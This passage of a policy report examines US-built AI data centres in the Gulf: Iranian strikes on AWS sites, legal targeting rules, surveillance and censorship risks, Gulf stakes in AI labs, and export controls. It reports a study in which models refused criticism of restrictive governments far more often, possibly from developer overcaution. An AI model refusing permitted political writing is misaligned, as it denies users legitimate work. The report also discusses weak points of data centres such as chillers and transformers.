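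Later attacks may explain part of the loss in Bahrain. The first strike impaired one zone, but damage later spread to several (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). AWS confirmed a second disruption on 24 March, after more drone attacks (Arab News, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). In early April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's centre in Bahrain, and a source told the Financial Times that an Iranian strike had damaged it (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026).

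On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards again claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain, this time with cruise missiles (Kamiar, 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). NDTV reported further claims, which neither Amazon nor Bahrain had confirmed at the time. Iran has announced the destruction of Amazon's Bahrain operation several times, so its statements are weak evidence of what it hit.

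### Why Iran attacked them

Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Attacking a data centre seems unlikely to reveal what its computers had been used for.

RUSI suggests three more plausible motives. Iran may have wanted to ruin the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest and to hurt the technology companies that drive the American stock market. It may have hoped to disrupt military computing, although RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. It may also have wanted ordinary people to feel the war when their banking apps stopped working.

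Two of these motives apply equally to a data centre with no military customers, so a company cannot make a Gulf site safe by refusing military work. After the strikes, an Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Oracle and Nvidia, both partners in Stargate UAE.

### The threat to Stargate UAE and its redesign

In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target. It included a map that purported to show the site, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public, but two people later confirmed to Reuters that the campus was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which Iran had attacked during the war.

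Emirati officials are revising the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times on 11 September. The first gigawatt will probably stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack, while the other four are likely to be split among several sites around the country. Officials are considering putting some facilities underground and those with the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. The UAE is mostly flat desert, but it has mountains in the north and north-east.

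The redesign also includes interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam drones' electronics. It will probably include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling too. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish how close the plan was to being final, or how it would affect costs and timing. G42 said work was going ahead as planned, but that it continuously reviewed the project's details.

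### Why data centres are easy to disable

An attacker could disable a data centre without hitting the chips, because it also depends on chillers, transformers and generators, many of which stand outdoors or on the roof. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on computing power, told the Financial Times that knocking out some of the chillers could take a site fully offline. Losing transformers may be worse, because large ones can take years to replace.

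Data centres are also hard to hide. Satellite images like those Cottier and Bye used to study Huawei's Horinger site would help a military planner choose what to hit.

The cables that connect a site to its customers are another weakness. Seventeen submarine cables run through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Breaks in four cables there in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to CSIS. The cause of the breaks is disputed. Similar breaks would not damage the chips in Abu Dhabi, but they would make it harder to serve distant customers, and serving those customers is much of the reason for building there.

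Oil plants have similar weaknesses to data centres. In 2019, drone strikes on two Saudi processing plants disrupted nearly half of the kingdom's oil production. Aramco restored its output within weeks, whereas AWS was still replacing equipment after six months. However, AWS was working in a country still under attack.

### What hardening, dispersal and air defence can do

AWS's fences, guards and cameras are designed to stop intruders and do nothing against a drone. Thick concrete would help against debris and near misses like the one in Bahrain. An underground hall would protect the chips, which are most of a site's cost. An attack could still shut down the site by hitting the power lines and cooling equipment, which would have to stay at the surface, but the operator would then have to replace chillers rather than tens of thousands of chips.

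Dispersing chips across sites limits how much computing power one hit can disable, but it suits inference better than training, which needs the chips close together. Dispersal within the UAE offers limited protection because the whole country is within range of Iranian drones and missiles. Iran impaired two of AWS's three zones there even though AWS had separated them.

Air defences have to stop almost every drone to protect a data centre. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they stop each drone with a probability of 95 per cent and Iran sends 20. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If the defences stop 99 per cent, the chance falls to 18 per cent, but Iran can raise it to 63 per cent by sending 100 drones. One drone would rarely destroy a campus, but it might hit a substation or a row of chillers.

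Such large attacks are affordable because a Shahed probably costs only tens of thousands of dollars. An interceptor for the American Patriot system costs several million. Guns, jammers and cheap interceptor drones narrow this cost gap, but they cannot stop ballistic missiles. Interceptors are also scarce in wartime, and using a battery to guard a data centre may leave a city or a desalination plant less protected. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, has suggested that companies committed to the Gulf may need missile defence for their data centres. The host country or the American military would probably supply it.

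### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict divides objects into military objectives and civilian objects, and prohibits attacks on civilian objects. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and attacking it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that contains this definition, but the definition binds them as customary law.

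For a data centre, the answer usually depends on how the military uses it now or plans to use it.

| What the data centre does | May an enemy attack it? |
|---|---|
| Serves only banks, shops and other civilian customers | No |
| Belongs to a company with military contracts, but does no military work itself | No |
| Once trained a military AI model, but has no current or planned military use | No |
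| Runs intelligence analysis for forces in the war, alongside civilian work | Yes, if the civilian harm is not excessive |
| Has an unknown use | No, under the prevailing view, unless the attacker has good enough information that it is military |

An attacker has to establish what a site is used for before attacking it. If Iran bombed the data centres to find out what they did, as its media suggested, it broke this rule.

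It is still unknown whether any military used the three AWS sites. The American military relies on AWS, but it generally requires cloud companies to keep its data in the United States or on its own premises. According to Just Security, forces are more likely to use a nearby commercial data centre to run AI, for which they need fast answers, than to store secrets. If the sites had no current or planned military use, the strikes were unlawful. If they did, the strikes' legality would depend on what Iran knew and how much civilian harm it should have expected.

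Governments increasingly classify data centres as "critical infrastructure", but Just Security notes that this gives the centres no extra protection under the rules on choosing targets. SMEX, a digital rights organisation in Beirut, argues that data centres should not count as lawful targets. It also wants governments and companies to take precautions to keep data centres from becoming targets, which implies that the centres' protection depends partly on how people use them.

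### Mixing civilian and military work

When a military uses part of a data centre, the whole building can become a lawful target. Cloud companies often separate customers only through software, so military and civilian data may be on the same machines, according to Lawfare. Civilian customers may not know that a military uses the same data centre.

Even when a data centre is a lawful target, the attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. Suppose a data centre runs both a hospital's records and software that selects targets for drones. The International Committee of the Red Cross would count the loss of the hospital's servers as civilian harm, but the United States and Israel would not, because they treat the building as a single military object. Both views would count patients who foreseeably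 died because doctors lost access to their records, but not the inconvenience of a banking app that stopped working.

Governments must also take feasible steps to protect civilians from attacks. One option is to keep military computing in separate buildings, as South Korea does with a dedicated defence data centre. The Emirati idea of putting military data inside mountains could serve the same purpose if the armed forces did not also use the main campus.

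Larry Ellison's promise to connect every Emirati government agency to Stargate UAE could weaken the site's legal protection if that includes the armed forces. According to Just Security, Iran's strikes started an armed conflict between Iran and the UAE, so Emirati military use could be enough to make the site a lawful target, even if American forces never used it. A clear ban on military work would strengthen the site's legal position but might not make it much safer, since Iran attacked AWS apparently without knowing who its customers were.

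### War insurance and the value of a Gulf site

Many commercial insurance policies exclude war, so companies must buy war cover separately. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that price is for one year, insuring all $30 billion of Stargate UAE would cost $1.5 billion a year. Few owners would insure the full amount at that price, and insurers were also limiting how much cover they offered.

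One paper's financial model of ten countries ranked the UAE first in peacetime. The paper then tested two war scenarios. The dollar values in the table apply the paper's percentages to an American site worth $10 billion.

| | Peace | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra delay | None | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in building costs, excluding computing equipment | None | 10% | 20% |
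| War insurance per year, as a share of investment | None | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with a US site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |
| Approximate value | $10.35 billion | $9.83 billion | $9.22 billion |

In the prolonged war scenario, the UAE falls to sixth of the ten countries. Based on what delays cost an American site, delay probably accounts for about half the loss in that scenario and more than half in the short war. These estimates are highly uncertain.

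A short war would not necessarily lead companies to build in the United States instead. If a moratorium delayed the American site by a year, that site would be worth about $9.46 billion, still less than the Emirati site after a short war. The Emirati site would be worth less than the delayed American one only in the prolonged war.

It is unclear which scenario is closer to reality. The United States and Iran were still fighting in July, or had resumed fighting, and the war had disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, through which the UAE imports building materials. Yet Khazna finished the first two Stargate buildings roughly on schedule. The assumed insurance prices may be too low, since even the prolonged scenario uses only a fifth of the reported wartime price. However, that wartime price may not last.

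The scenarios also do not appear to count the revenue a company would lose if an attack closed its data centre after it opened. At nearly $200 million a month, closing a 100-megawatt site for six months would cost about $1.2 billion. Each percentage point of annual risk would add about $12 million a year in expected losses, or roughly $100 million over twelve years at the model's 6 per cent discount rate. An annual risk of 3.5 per cent, or about one such closure every thirty years, would cancel the UAE's peacetime advantage of $350 million. AWS opened its Emirati region in 2022 and lost much of it less than four years later. One war is too little evidence for a reliable estimate, but a risk of several per cent a year seems plausible.

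### How the sites could draw the United States into a war

American companies with tens of billions of dollars of equipment in the Gulf would expect the US government to help protect it. CSIS argued shortly before the war that computing power, like oil, would tie the United States to the region much more closely than its official strategy implies. That strategy, published in 2025, gives the Middle East a lower priority than before.

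Protecting foreign commerce has drawn the United States into fighting in the Gulf before. In 1987 it put Kuwaiti oil tankers under the American flag and sent warships to escort them past Iran. The following April an Iranian mine badly damaged an American frigate, and the US Navy attacked Iranian ships and oil platforms in response. Defending a data centre could escalate in a similar way. Washington might send an air-defence battery to guard it, Iran might kill some of the crew, and the president would face pressure to retaliate.

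The United States was already at war with Iran when drones hit AWS in March 2026, so that attack is not an example of a data centre drawing it into a war. It also had troops at Al Dhafra long before anyone planned a data centre nearby, so Stargate UAE adds to an existing commitment. Losing one gigawatt would by itself set American AI developers back only about three weeks, which would be a poor reason to go to war. The deaths of American engineers would probably matter more to a president than the lost computing power.

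Investment in the Gulf could also encourage restraint. A company with a large site in Abu Dhabi has good reason to lobby against a war with Iran, and the UAE would also lobby against one. But Iran would gain a way to pressure the US government, since it could threaten American property without attacking US territory.

UNIDIR warns that a country at war might strike data centres in neutral states if its enemy's military relied on them. A government that hosted American military computing could therefore be attacked in a conflict it had tried to stay out of.

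### Whether the type of government matters

This risk arguably comes from the region rather than from autocracy. Iran attacked a nearby country that hosted American forces and companies, and the UAE's lack of democracy was not the reason. Data centres in South Korea, a democracy, are within range of North Korean missiles, while Malaysia, a hybrid regime, has no comparable enemy next door. A rule against building in autocracies would therefore be an imprecise way to avoid missile attacks.

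The non-democratic countries that offer the most money and electricity are within reach of an Iranian attack, so a company that builds there takes on military risk as well as the risks of non-democratic government. That form of government may also make the military risk harder to judge. Freedom House gives the UAE no points for government openness, and a tenant might never learn that the armed forces were using a neighbouring building.

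Data centres in the United States are exposed too, because their chillers and transformers also sit in the open. Winter-Levy expects attacks on data centres to spread beyond the Middle East. In 2013 rifle fire knocked out 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with drones hidden in lorries. A foreign state could try a similar attack on a data centre in Texas.

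To attack a data centre in the United States, Iran would have to smuggle people or weapons into the country and would risk a war with the United States, whereas it could launch drones at Bahrain repeatedly from its own territory. An attack on an American site is therefore much less likely, although it could do more damage to the industry because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power. A company that wanted a backup in case of such an attack would have some reason to build abroad, but it could build in Canada, which is well out of range of Iran's drones.

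## What the host government can do with the computing power and its investments

A government that hosts a foreign data centre can use it to strengthen its own rule. It can rent computing power for its police and armed forces, ask for models that suit its politics, and buy shares in AI developers. Emirati and Saudi agencies have spied on critics for years, and Gulf funds now own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But there appears to be no public case of the Emirati or Saudi government using a large American-run AI data centre for repression or war.

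### Surveillance

Both governments have used Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, against journalists, lawyers and activists, according to SMEX. Dubai's police run Oyoon, a network of 300,000 cameras with software that recognises faces and number plates. Emirati authorities also allegedly monitored people through ToTok, a messaging app with links to G42, though one of the app's founders denied this.

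None of this required a frontier data centre, and a rough calculation suggests that much wider surveillance would not either. Suppose the UAE's 11 million residents each write 1,000 words of messages a day. Reading them all would take about 90,000 people working eight hours a day. An AI chip running a fairly small model could plausibly screen 5,000 words a second. At that rate, 25 chips could do the same work, and would cost about $130,000 a month at the Carnegie model's rental price.

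Video takes more computing power. If one chip can follow 100 cameras, Oyoon would need 3,000 chips, which would draw about 9 megawatts. Washington approved more than ten times as many chips, 35,000, for G42 in November 2025. Emirati operators may also get about a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus, or about 64,000 chips in its first gigawatt.

The government's main constraint is therefore access to people's data. Apps such as WhatsApp encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, so a security agency would want spyware or an app of its own. Chatbot conversations stored in the country could be another source. OpenAI lets customers with paid business or education accounts, and developers who build on its models, keep their data in the UAE (The National, 2025). This gives the state legal control over the data.

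SMEX expects AI to make surveillance more automated and harder to detect. A capable model could also do work that now takes a trained investigator, such as reading years of a suspect's messages and working out who might organise a protest. A data centre with the best American models would help a security agency more with this work than with facial recognition, although the agency could instead run a free open-weight model on its own chips.

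### Military use

The Emirati state is already investing in AI weapons. In November 2025 its arms group, EDGE, announced a joint venture with the American company Anduril to build autonomous aircraft. The aircraft run on small onboard chips, so the armed forces would use a large data centre mostly to train the software, run simulations and analyse intelligence. The idea of storing military data inside mountains suggests that Emirati officials expect the armed forces to use some of the Abu Dhabi campus.

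A realistic concern about the UAE is that AI would make it more effective in regional conflicts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that authoritarian powers would gain tools for "military dominance abroad" if they pulled ahead in AI. This is a reasonable worry about China but less realistic for the UAE, which depends on American chips and missile defences and is unlikely to dominate other countries soon.

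### Whether AI makes rulers less dependent on people

Even a dictator needs workers to produce the wealth that the state taxes, officials to carry out orders, and soldiers to put down revolts. Any of them can refuse, which limits what the dictator can do. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this limit by replacing soldiers and officials. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about workers in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They compare AI to oil, which can give a government so much income that it has little reason to educate its citizens or listen to them.

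History supports parts of the argument. In 2011 Egypt's army announced that it would not use force against protesters, and President Hosni Mubarak soon fell. An army of machines would have obeyed an order to use force. The best evidence on AI comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman of facial recognition purchases by Chinese police. Local authorities bought more of the technology after protests. Good weather normally brings more people out to protest, but it then had less effect in the places that had bought more. The study measured only local unrest, so it does not show whether facial recognition helps a government survive.

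The argument about workers matters less in the Gulf, because its rulers already depend largely on oil and foreign labour. But they still spend heavily to keep citizens content. When uprisings spread through the region in 2011, the Saudi king promised about $130 billion in new spending. Cheaper surveillance could reduce the need for such concessions by making a revolt harder to organise.

Abu Dhabi also plans to spend 13 billion dirhams, about $3.5 billion, on becoming an "AI-native" government by 2027. The stated aim is efficiency, and uses such as speeding up building permits are harmless. But replacing officials with AI would also leave fewer people who could leak an order or refuse to carry it out. For now, a ruler who replaced officials with American models would depend on an American company instead. He would depend on it less if open-weight models became good enough for the same work.

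### Influence on how models behave

In February 2026 OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). The chatbot would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI planned to train an existing model further, which costs far less than building a new one. The company would still offer the standard ChatGPT in the UAE and tell users when local law blocked an answer.

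OpenAI could make these adjustments in California, so censorship does not technically require a local data centre. The data centre matters more for the bargaining power it gives the host government, because a company with a large site in Abu Dhabi has more to lose by refusing a request.

Gulf developers also make their own models. Humain launched an Arabic chatbot in August 2025 and described it as "fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage", according to The New Arab's *Halal-GPT* (2025). A Saudi government agency had started the project. Gizmodo says the chatbot will certainly comply with censorship, but bases this on Saudi Arabia's record rather than tests of the model.

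Jais 2, a family of Arabic models from a G42 company and its partners, is easier to examine because its weights are public. The developers' own paper, *Jais 2* (2026), describes tests of whether the models treat both sides of political questions appropriately. The largest model averaged 88.7 out of 100 on Arabic safety benchmarks, slightly ahead of Falcon-H1, another Emirati model, but that score does not show whether the model will criticise the ruling family.

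Some evidence suggests that a developer's home country affects its models. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 24 political issues and found that China's DeepSeek consistently supported the Chinese government, while the others mostly did not. Changing the language of the question shifted the answers more than any other method tested. A model that learns Arabic largely from censored newspapers might therefore reproduce their political views, even without instructions to do so.

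American models can also favour restrictive governments even when they are not hosted in the Gulf. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten widely used models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about restrictive countries and 14 per cent of those about permissive ones. Suzor's *An Export We Don’t Want* lists Saudi Arabia among the restrictive countries, along with Cambodia, China, Thailand and Turkey. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders such as the Saudi crown prince, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump.

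The Board sent its requests from Australia, mostly to servers in the United States, and could not determine the cause. The models may have learned the pattern from their training data, or developers may have made them too cautious. Either way, keeping data centres out of the Gulf would not solve the problem. Providers may also treat users differently by location. In a doctoral dissertation, Lipphardt tested 15 models from 12 locations and found that their content filtering rates differed by up to 60 per cent.

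Censoring a chatbot may also be less effective than censoring a website. Albergotti points out that users can often trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, and that dissidents can run open models on a phone.

### Gulf stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala founded MGX, Abu Dhabi's main AI investor. Officials conceived it in 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, and it aims to manage more than $100 billion (Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026)). Sheikh Tahnoun chairs MGX and also controls G42.

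The table draws on *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026), Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), Zawya and Fortune (2026). The amounts, except Humain's $3 billion, are for whole funding rounds because the funds have mostly not disclosed how much they invested in each.

| Investor | Reported investments |
|---|---|
| MGX (UAE) | OpenAI: co-led a $122 billion round. Anthropic: co-led a $30 billion round, joined a $65 billion round and bought more when the company went public. xAI: joined a $20 billion round |
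| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic: joined rounds of $13 billion, $30 billion and $65 billion. xAI: joined a round in December 2024 |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | xAI: $3 billion, since converted into shares in SpaceX, which merged with xAI |

These investments have been very profitable. MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic by 19 November 2026. But the investments seem to give the funds little formal control. Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI, yet its $3 billion investment was a little over 1 per cent of xAI's value at the merger, and a much smaller share of the combined company's.

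No public document appears to give a Gulf fund a board seat at Anthropic or OpenAI, or a say over either company's models, though investors sometimes have private agreements that entitle them to information. A trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and a single share held through the founders' company carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors.

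SMEX worries that MGX's investment in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme, could let Gulf governments influence how developers train models. Paying for buildings and chips does not by itself give an investor any say over training data. A controlling owner can have that say, but Gulf funds do not have that kind of control. *Position* (2026), which warns that censors could adopt the methods developers use to shape models' behaviour, cites Elon Musk's public promises to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI.

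Investors tied to the host government are more likely to gain influence through what they can offer or withhold than through board seats. Sheikh Tahnoun, for example, chairs one of OpenAI's investors, controls the company building its Abu Dhabi site, and advises the government that wants its own version of ChatGPT. These roles would lead OpenAI to take his wishes seriously even if he had no seat on its board.

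### Amodei's message on Gulf money

Anthropic once declined Saudi money on national security grounds, according to The American Bazaar, but in July 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, even though this would "enrich dictators". WIRED obtained the message, and The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes from it. Amodei estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest and thought it would be much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He wrote that a business could hardly follow the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success".

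Amodei wanted the investment to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial". According to WIRED, he still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East because they would give authoritarian governments control over part of AI's supply chain. He also acknowledged that investors could gain soft power if a company hoped they would invest again.

Anthropic has since become less dependent on any one investor. It had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power, so it may need to raise much more, and investors could regain the soft power Amodei described.

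### Emirati investors and the Trump family

Sheikh Tahnoun also has business ties to the family of Donald Trump, whose government licenses his chips. In January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that a company Sheikh Tahnoun backed had agreed to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, for $500 million. Eric Trump signed the agreement four days before his father's inauguration in January 2025.

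World Liberty announced in May 2025 that MGX would use its digital currency, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. World Liberty holds a dollar in reserve for each coin and earns interest on the reserves. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in use. The two governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus later that month.

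World Liberty said that the sale of the stake had nothing to do with chips and that neither Trump nor Steve Witkoff, the US envoy whose family co-founded the company, had taken part in it. Trump said he did not know about the investment and that his sons handled the business. The White House denied any conflict of interest. The New York Times examined the Binance payment and the chip agreement in September 2025 and found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other.

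The president's family was earning money from a man whose company needed the president's approval for the chips. The administration also had commercial and strategic reasons to approve them, and might have done so without the payments. The conflict of interest exists even if it changed no decision, and it makes the administration's assurances that the Emirati sites are safe harder to trust.

### The case for engagement

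Supporters of engagement argue that the projects reduce Gulf economies' dependence on oil and bring useful services to the region. SMEX, though critical of Gulf governments, agrees that Western companies often serve Arabic speakers badly. Meta, for example, came close to banning the word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", from its platforms. Models that understood local dialects could improve content moderation, healthcare and education.

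Working with Gulf governments also gives American companies and the US government a chance to attach conditions. If they stayed away, Gulf agencies could use Chinese open-weight models, over which Washington would have no say. A chatbot that tells users when the law has blocked an answer is better than one that omits information without saying so.

Earlier technology sales give little reason to expect that conditions on a sale will prevent repression. The Emirati human rights defender Ahmed Mansoor was targeted with spyware from three foreign companies in turn between 2011 and 2016, which suggests that changing suppliers was easy. He has been in prison since 2017. The American contractor CyberPoint worked on cybersecurity for the UAE under a US licence that restricted spying on Americans. Reuters reported in 2019 that the UAE had moved the work to an Emirati company, DarkMatter, where former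 American intelligence staff helped hack activists and journalists. Three of the former intelligence staff agreed in 2021 to pay nearly $1.7 million to resolve US criminal charges.

A supplier that keeps control of its product can at least stop abuse once it finds out. In 2021 a London court found that agents of Dubai's ruler had used NSO's Pegasus spyware to hack the phones of his former wife and her lawyers, which he denied. NSO had already ended its contract. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on its cloud. Microsoft learned of this from the press, which suggests that even an American operator may not know what a government customer is doing.

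Conditions have worked better when they concerned China, as with G42's break with Huawei. The threat of losing American chips might also help protect human rights, but Washington does not seem to have tried using it that way. The published terms of the 2025 agreements do not appear to restrict the use of the chips against dissidents. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (2025) accuses Washington of putting economic and national interests ahead of human rights.

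## Safeguards in export rules, contracts and hardware

The most advanced chips in a Gulf data centre generally need US export approval, so the US government can set conditions on who receives and uses them. Companies can add their own conditions in contracts, and engineers can build some protections into the chips. These safeguards work fairly well against smuggling, much less well against a host government that pressures a tenant, and almost not at all against missile attacks.

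### Export rules from 2023 to mid-2026

In October 2023 the Biden administration extended its controls on AI chip exports, which had targeted China, to dozens of other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Sellers had to apply for licences, which the Commerce Department decided case by case. In 2024 the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created a faster route for trusted data centres with its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. A company that disclosed its customers and security arrangements, and agreed to American inspections, could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment.

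The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, officially BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have extended chip export licensing to the whole world. Close allies could have imported chips almost freely, while China and other embargoed countries would have remained shut out. More than 120 other countries would have faced national caps on chip imports, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that welcomed the repeal.

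The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in this middle group. The basic cap was about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, though companies that met strict security standards could have imported more. In November 2025, Washington approved 35,000 GB300 chips for G42. These have the computing power of about 87,500 H100s, which is more than the UAE's basic cap would have allowed. The rule also included the first export control on model weights, which covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations.

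BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. This was two days before most companies had to comply, and the same day Trump arrived in Riyadh to start his Gulf tour. Licensing for the Gulf went back to case-by-case decisions.

The withdrawal also left it unclear whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence to buy advanced chips. About a year later, the Commerce Department said in guidance that they did. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, and nobody seems to know how many chips that was. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim called on the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about it (South China Morning Post's *Senators blast Trump for allowing AI chips to be sent*).

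### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued the replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), eighteen months after the withdrawal. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, but BIS may still change it after public comments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's press release (2026).

Its main new control covers the renting of computing power. BIS had decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide "significant" computing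 power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. The owner or operator then needs the licence, even if it had no part in the original export. BIS decides these applications case by case.

A second part of the rule requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt as long as the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster. Saudi Arabia has long been in one of these groups, so Humain probably still needs licences. The UAE has been in the same group, but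 the July 2026 relaxation gave approved Emirati organisations easier access.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 1 December 2026 | Monthly reports begin for exempt shipments to the five countries |
| 19 January 2027 | The comment period ends |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for a licence if a data centre already provides significant computing power to Chinese companies |

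### How much computing power counts as significant

The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. To calculate this for a chip, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or 200 to 300 GB300s. That many GB300s would draw less than a megawatt, or under half a per cent of the 200 megawatts now in commissioning at Stargate UAE.

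This limit is strict for training but looser for inference. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but they could run nearly 60 copies of a one-terabyte model.

A Chinese company could stay under the threshold by renting from several data centres. BIS adds up the computing power of linked sites that share work, but apparently not that of independent sites. Ten unconnected sites with 750 H100s each would be nearly useless for a single large training run, but they could still be used to answer users' requests.

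The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. These systems run on the same chips as chatbots, so an operator may have to trust a customer who says a large cluster is used only for recommendations.

### What the UAE and Saudi licences require

The US government has not published the licences for G42 and Humain, and export control law generally keeps such documents confidential. When the Commerce Department announced the approvals in November 2025, it said both companies had to meet rigorous security and reporting requirements but did not list them. In the May 2025 agreements, the UAE promised to prevent diversion and work with Washington on customer checks. American cloud companies were to operate about 80 per cent of the Emirati capacity.

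Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in 2024 that the company's agreement with G42 allowed it to seek financial penalties through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. Arbitration there avoids Emirati courts, but a penalty would not undo the theft of a model. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its latest licences for the UAE had come with stricter technical safeguards, but it did not publish the full terms.

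The terms for some chip sales to China are more public than those for the Gulf. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) lists conditions including checks against unauthorised remote access and a cap on exports at half the volume sold in the United States. Publishing similar conditions for the Gulf would reveal few security secrets and would let outsiders judge whether the conditions are strict enough.

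There is little public evidence of compliance. No case of diversion from G42 or Humain appears to have become public. Georgia Adamson of CSIS visited one Emirati data centre and found its security robust, but her visit was not an audit, and neither government seems to have published one.

Congress can find out more than the public can, because the law lets the senior minority member of the responsible committee demand export licensing records. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who holds that position on the Senate Banking Committee, used a statutory power in July 2026 to obtain information about enforcement against China, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

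### American operators

As a safeguard, US policy relies most on having American companies run the data centres. The operator controls the logins, keeps the usage records and decides which customers get access. It is subject to American courts and could lose its government contracts if it helped a barred customer. An Emirati official or a Khazna employee who wanted to use the chips would normally have to get access from the operator.

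The operator mostly monitors its own compliance, and the US government relies on its reports. This works best when their interests match. A cloud company has a strong reason to notice missing chips, because losing them costs it money, but less reason to look closely at a large customer who pays on time.

The host country also keeps control over the building, the power supply and visas when an American company operates the data centre. A contract can forbid Khazna to interfere, but the host country's national security adviser controls Khazna, so the contract's value depends on the government's willingness to honour it.

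### Customer checks

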